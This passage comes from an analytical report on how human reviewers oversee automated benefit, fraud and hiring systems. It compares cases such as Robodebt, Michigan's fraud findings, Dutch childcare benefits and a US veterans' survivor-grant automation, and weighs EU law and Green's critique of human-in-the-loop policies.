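Many recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because they needed to work faster, their managers wanted it, and applicants were using it too. Yet they reported only slight gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, may lose the skills they need to oversee the software.

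The interviews show how recruiters saw their work, but can't establish how many decisions AI changed or whether those decisions got worse. The researchers looked for people who used generative AI. Only 19 of the 560 they contacted on LinkedIn took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions. Three participants also withheld details because of company policy.

### From the laboratory to a caseworker's queue

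None of these studies tested benefits caseworkers. Gaudeul and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 that come closer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied automation bias and "selective adherence" to advice in public-sector decisions. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied "street-level bureaucrats", officials who deal directly with the public. Their main finding, given in the article's title, is that these officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. If the same is true of benefits caseworkers, they would be least likely to catch a false flag when they already suspected the claimant.

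A caseworker usually decides whether one person meets the conditions for a benefit, rather than choosing between two similar claimants. If she has time to phone an employer or ask for a payslip, she may catch mistakes that participants in the experiments had no way to find.

The experiments were also short and had few consequences for participants. Nobody had to justify an override to a manager, as Polish counsellors did, or risk dismissal for departing from a forecast, as naviHealth employees reportedly did. Such pressure could make caseworkers follow software more closely than the European professionals did. But a caseworker who handles similar claims for years may learn which flags are unreliable, if she finds out what happened to the people she refused.

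It is therefore reasonable to expect biased recommendations to influence caseworkers in the same direction as the people in the experiments, but not to assume that caseworkers would follow 55% or 90% of them. Neither figure can be used to calculate how often caseworkers would catch false fraud flags.

To measure that catch rate, researchers could give real caseworkers test files with planted false flags, and randomly vary how much time the caseworkers have and whether they see the flag before or after reading the file. If caseworkers caught 50% of the false flags under one arrangement and 60% under another, the researchers would need almost 400 false flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each caseworker reviewed several files, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

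## The review designs compared

No experiment has measured how often benefits caseworkers catch false flags, so the cases are the best available comparison of review designs. Agencies and employers put reviewers at different points in the process, gave them different evidence and let them change different things. In the table, "adverse only" means reviewers examined only outputs that went against the person concerned, and a dash means little has been published on the point. The table omits Rotterdam's welfare model and iTutorGroup because nobody has published what people there did with the output.

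| Case | When a person came in | What the person saw | Power to override | Time or targets | Outcomes reviewed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, computer alone | On appeal | The appeal file | Yes, for that claimant | – | Adverse only | Employees, appeal judges, auditors |
| Michigan, with staff | Before the fraud finding | Averaged wages and any replies | Little, because of decision trees | – | Adverse only | The agency, on re-examination |
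| Robodebt, online | After the debt, on appeal | The appeal file | Yes, for that debt | Over 20,000 notifications a week | Adverse only | Staff, tribunal members |
| Robodebt, staffed versions | Before the debt | Annual wages and any payslips | Only with payslips | – | Adverse only | Tribunal members, Solicitor-General |
| Australian jobseekers | Before cancellation | Provider's notes, jobseeker's account | On the excuse, not the cancellation | – | Adverse only | Outside lawyers |
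| Dutch childcare benefit | Before the decision | The application, not the score or reason | Yes, within a strict law | Caseload matched to staff numbers | Mostly high-risk, some random | Regulator, parliament |
| Dutch student grants | When choosing home visits | The risk score | Yes | – | Some of both | Journalists, students' lawyers |
| Arkansas home care | Before the calculation | The patient, not the formula's workings | No | – | Neither | Recipients, legal aid lawyers |
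| Idaho care budgets | After the budget, on request | Case papers, often without the scoring booklet | Only for health and safety | – | Adverse only | Participants, their lawyers |
| Polish jobseekers | During the interview | The answers and the profile | Yes, with a written reason | About five minutes an interview | Both | Campaigners, researchers |
| UK child benefit, first rollout | Before payments stopped | Little except a travel match | Yes, but with little evidence to use | 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week | Adverse only | Claimants who phoned |
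| UnitedHealth nursing-home stays | Before a denial | Medical records and the forecast | Yes | Reported targets of 3%, then 1% | Adverse only, for physicians | Journalists |
| Services Australia promotions | After the tests | Candidates who had passed | Not for earlier failures | 18,000 applications | Favourable only | Promotion review committees |
| UK employers | After scoring | All scores, but mainly high scorers' answers | Yes | Many applications | Mostly favourable | The data protection regulator |
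| Workday's customers | Disputed | Ratings, if switched on | Yes, according to Workday | – | Disputed | Rejected applicants |

No single weakness in the table explains every failure. Most rows contain several, so the table can't show how much harm each one did.

### Why more reviewers may change little

Before a reviewer can stop a wrong output, she has to open the file, find evidence of the error in it, recognise the error and have the power to change the result. Her catch rate is therefore a product:

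$$c = o \times e \times r \times a$$

Here $o$ is the share of wrong outputs that she opens, and $e$ is the share of those that have evidence of the error. Of the errors with evidence, $r$ is the share she recognises, and $a$ is the share of recognised errors she can correct.

Suppose reviewers open 80% of the wrong outputs, half of those files contain the evidence, reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they could see, and they can correct 75% of those. They catch 24%. Hiring enough people to open every file raises the catch rate to 30%. Putting the evidence in 90% of the files, with the same staff, raises it to 43%. If reviewers have no power to change anything, the catch rate is zero however many of them there are. (These figures are invented, and extra staff might also find more evidence if they had time to look for it.)

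### No person at the decisive step

Michigan's automated fraud findings and the online version of Robodebt fit this explanation best. The Australian jobseeker cancellations fit it in a narrower sense, because an officer judged the excuse but nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate. The Dutch childcare cases don't fit, since staff made every decision.

The fix is to have a person examine the case before the decision takes effect, which requires staff. In the UK pilot, a payroll check of this kind spared about 27% of the eligible people whom the travel data had matched. But Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled, so adding staff is not enough.

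### Missing reasons and missing authority

Dutch reviewers didn't know why the model had selected an application, and Idaho's hearing officers usually couldn't check the booklet behind a participant's scores. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes fraud detection algorithms in many countries as opaque "black boxes". But a lack of reasons can't explain why review failed in the later versions of Robodebt. Staff knew that the debts came from dividing annual wages by 26, because they did the division themselves.

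A reviewer needs the reason for a flag and a way to check it. The person whose case was flagged also needs the reason, because they are often the only one who knows that a record is out of date. Adding reviewers who don't know the reason would mostly increase the number of general requests for documents.

Arkansas nurses lacked the authority to restore hours they thought a patient needed, and Idaho's care managers had to refuse plans that exceeded the budget. Polish counsellors could change any profile but seldom did, so lack of authority doesn't explain the failure there. Where reviewers do lack authority, the remedy is to change the rules so that they can act on what they find. Idaho staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered while they still had the power to do so. Hiring more nurses in Arkansas would have allowed more interviews without changing the hours patients received.

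### Time and targets

Polish counsellors had about 15 seconds for each question, and UK hiring managers had far more applications than they could read. Green, whose critique of human review policies appears below, told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). But the officers who dealt with Australian jobseekers took the time to speak to them and overturned 27% of the alleged failures, and the unlawful cancellations still continued.

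Adding staff can ease a shortage of time, but it is hard to work out how many are needed. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines a call centre in Missouri where people applying for food assistance had to complete an interview. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons, chiefly because applicants couldn't complete the interview, and a court ruled that the system violated due process. Callers who gave up usually had to ring again, which added to the number of calls. The standard staffing formula assumes that people who hang up don't call back, so it underestimates the staff needed.

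The Missouri agency had estimated that it needed at least 150 more people. Daw and colleagues calculate that it could achieve the same improvement with fewer if it also made other changes, such as shortening calls or asking people to renew their claims less often. This result comes from a model that the agency hasn't tested in practice. The same reasoning probably applies to flags. An agency that stops issuing its least reliable flags gives reviewers more time for the others and makes fewer false accusations.

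Hiring more reviewers does not fix the problems caused by a target. If naviHealth had hired twice as many care coordinators, each would still have had to keep stays within 1% of the forecast. The solution is to drop the target and judge staff on a random sample of their decisions. The sample needs to include decisions that followed the forecast, so that staff who disagree with the software are not the only ones who have to justify themselves.

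### Reading only one kind of outcome

This explanation fits the UK employers and the Services Australia promotions, where people looked mainly at candidates who were already doing well. It doesn't fit Poland, where counsellors dealt with every profile, whether it gave the jobseeker a wide choice of help or almost none.

Benefit agencies usually did the opposite and examined only suspicious cases. This is less harmful to claimants, since reviewers can stop wrongful refusals only if they look at adverse outputs. Seeing only suspicious cases can still make reviewers too suspicious, as may have happened when UnitedHealthcare tested a tool that approved the easy requests. The agency also learns nothing about errors in the cases it never reviews.

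Reading a random sample of the unread cases is a quick way to repair the review. In the earlier invented example of a hiring tool, 15 of the 500 candidates rated red could do the job well. Reading 100 of the red applications at random would take less than seven hours and give the employer a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 15. Finding one would show that the tool rejects good candidates, but to find the others, the employer would have to rescore the applications or have someone read the rest. Extra managers would help with this only if somebody told them to start at the bottom of the list.

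### A rule that no caseworker can correct

Australia and Michigan averaged wages over weeks when people hadn't worked. Dutch law, as the courts then read it, required the benefits office to reclaim everything even when the shortfall was small. Australian officials thought cancellation was automatic when the law had made it a choice. In any of these cases, a reviewer who followed her instructions would have approved the wrong result. In the formula, $r$ is close to zero because the result contained no error under the rule she had been given.

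The UK child benefit case doesn't fit, because the requirement to live in the UK was sound and a payroll record could show that a particular match was wrong.

In the study of 71 US court dockets, Gules-Guctas traced the unlawful results to the translation of statutes into code, which suggests that wrong rules are common among the failures that end in litigation. She argues that these errors are not isolated or purely technical, and that they require coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of troubleshooting afterwards. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm driven Decision making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), an earlier review of lawsuits, also warns of errors in the design and execution of algorithms used to decide benefits. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers who built wrong rules into benefit systems did so more often by mistake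 or inattention than on purpose.

Court cases probably make wrong rules look more common than they are. A faulty formula affects thousands of people in the same way, which gives lawyers a reason to sue and a common complaint to argue. A caseworker's careless approval of one false flag is unlikely to reach federal court.

Some wrong rules are easy to fix once somebody finds them. Daw and colleagues mention *Barry v. Lyon*, in which an automated match had added a condition for food assistance that federal law didn't contain. The agency only had to remove the match. Finding the fault is often harder, but it can help a lot to test the system on a few invented claimants whose correct results are already known. An invented worker who earned all her wages before she claimed would have exposed the fault in income averaging in the first test.

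Outsiders can also find faults. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from a Dutch city's staff, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations to map how the city governs its welfare program. They identified hazards that the public register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful denials and decisions that claimants couldn't contest. Adding caseworkers to a system with a wrong rule could make matters worse, because each signature suggests somebody has checked the result.

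The last column of the table also supports looking beyond the individual case. Michigan's employees did persuade their director that the computer was finding fraud too often, but people outside the process exposed most of the other failures. In her earlier dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Gules-Guctas concluded that redress depended on claimants' persistence and on whether they could bring a due process claim. A fault that mainly affects people who give up easily may therefore last a long time. (Faults that staff noticed and quietly fixed wouldn't have become public cases, so the column probably understates what reviewers achieve.)

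### Automated grants to veterans' survivors

An agency can also let software grant benefits but leave refusals to people. The US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) does this with monthly payments to the families of veterans who died of a service-related injury or illness. Software reads the application and death certificate and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets all of them, the software can grant the benefit and write the letter without human involvement. It sends every other claim to staff.

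The US Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) examined a sample of 160 of about 8,100 such grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The available evidence supported most of them, but at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural deficiency, according to VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026).

Some of the deficiencies were trivial, such as an internal code sheet that listed information in the wrong order in about 6,500 cases. Others could matter later. Most decisions named only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 decision notices left out the findings in the survivor's favour. Such findings generally bind the agency in future decisions, so a widow who won her claim could still need them in a later dispute.

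Nine of the 160 grants resulted in improper payments, which include underpayments as well as overpayments. VA OIG cautiously reports that at least 2% of all the grants resulted in improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. Its central estimates are about 5% and $6.7 million, but these are very uncertain because they are based on nine cases.

Staff used a weaker quality checklist for automated decisions than for manual ones. It tested whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit, but not whether the letter contained everything the law requires. In April 2020, the month before the automation began, an analyst reported that the decisions didn't list all the evidence. The office closed the report that same month without acting.

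VBA replied that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements. It also said that the two checklists would never be identical, because manual checks look for variation between employees, which software doesn't have. That is a fair reason to check different things, but not to leave out the content of the letter, because software that applies a faulty template will make the same mistake in every letter. VBA agreed to revise the checklist, and VA OIG closed that recommendation on July 8, 2026. The office's recommendation to correct the decisions and letters was still open.

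This design has an important advantage for claimants, because software can't refuse anyone. But the audit didn't cover claims that went to staff, so it can't show how many eligible survivors staff refused. It also didn't apply the same test to a sample of grants made by staff. Managers said that staff also often wrote shorter explanations than the manual then required, so some of the deficiencies may be just as common in staff decisions.

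Congress wanted a person to stay involved, and in a 2022 law it told the department to plan its new systems on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plan Congress received didn't disclose that some survivor benefits were already automated end to end.

### What European law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

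These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 deals well with missing reasons and missing authority, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, doesn't prohibit targets like naviHealth's, and doesn't require anyone to read the rejected applications. Awareness of bias may also achieve little by itself, since the professionals in the European Commission's experiment still favoured men after a warning. According to recital 12, the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a formula like Robodebt's.

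European data protection law already applies, and courts have started to look at what reviewers do in practice. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low.

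The CJEU wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency then wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

By the same reasoning, a hiring tool's rating could count as a decision if European employers nearly always rejected applicants with a low one. It wouldn't be enough for the vendor to say its customers have full control. However, the ruling gives no figure for "strongly", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A benefits agency could use the exception for decisions that legislation authorises. It would then have to offer safeguards,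 including human intervention, but the intervention could be a review after the refusal.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human review behind Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said a risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), the judges found that Uber hadn't shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court's view of the review.

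The drivers asked for information, not for their accounts back. Three of the four in the deactivation case succeeded, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. In a linked case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how the company allocated rides. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, writes that the judges largely granted the requests in the three cases they decided that day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that trade secrecy did not justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions.

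Enforcement was slow. In October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

The Uber ruling is valuable because the company had to prove that its review was real. Michigan's records of who had completed each step, or a log of which applications a recruiter opened, would be useful evidence in such a case. But a team could satisfy the judges by reading every file carefully and still apply a wrong rule. Neither the two rulings nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires anyone to measure that share.

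### Whether review rules can do harm

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility, because they can always blame an operator for not catching the error.

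Several of the cases support him. HMRC and Services Australia both defended their systems by saying that staff made the decisions. Even if staff did, that doesn't show that anyone was in a position to catch an error.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. In *Humans in the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) similarly consider it most effective to start by asking whether an algorithm is appropriate.

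Human review sometimes works, and Green accepts that better design may help. Danish recruiters contacted a more balanced group of candidates than their software recommended, and the UK payroll check spared some eligible parents. Rules on human involvement can also expose sham reviews. The Uber drivers could challenge the Kraków team's work only because the law distinguished real review from automated decisions.

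Green's alternative also has a weakness, because public approval depends on what officials disclose. An Australian Cabinet committee approved the Robodebt proposal from a submission that didn't mention averaging, and Congress received a plan that didn't explain the automated grants to survivors.

Yet the successful examples also support Green's demand for evidence. HMRC dropped its payroll check even though a pilot had shown how many people it cleared. A duty to seek approval again might have saved the check. The disagreement is about what an agency should do when nobody has tested the review. Green would have the agency wait for evidence. That is the better answer for a system that stops payments or accuses people of fraud, because an untested reviewer may catch almost no errors. It is less convincing for a system that can only grant benefits, where waiting would delay payments to people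 who are mostly entitled to them.
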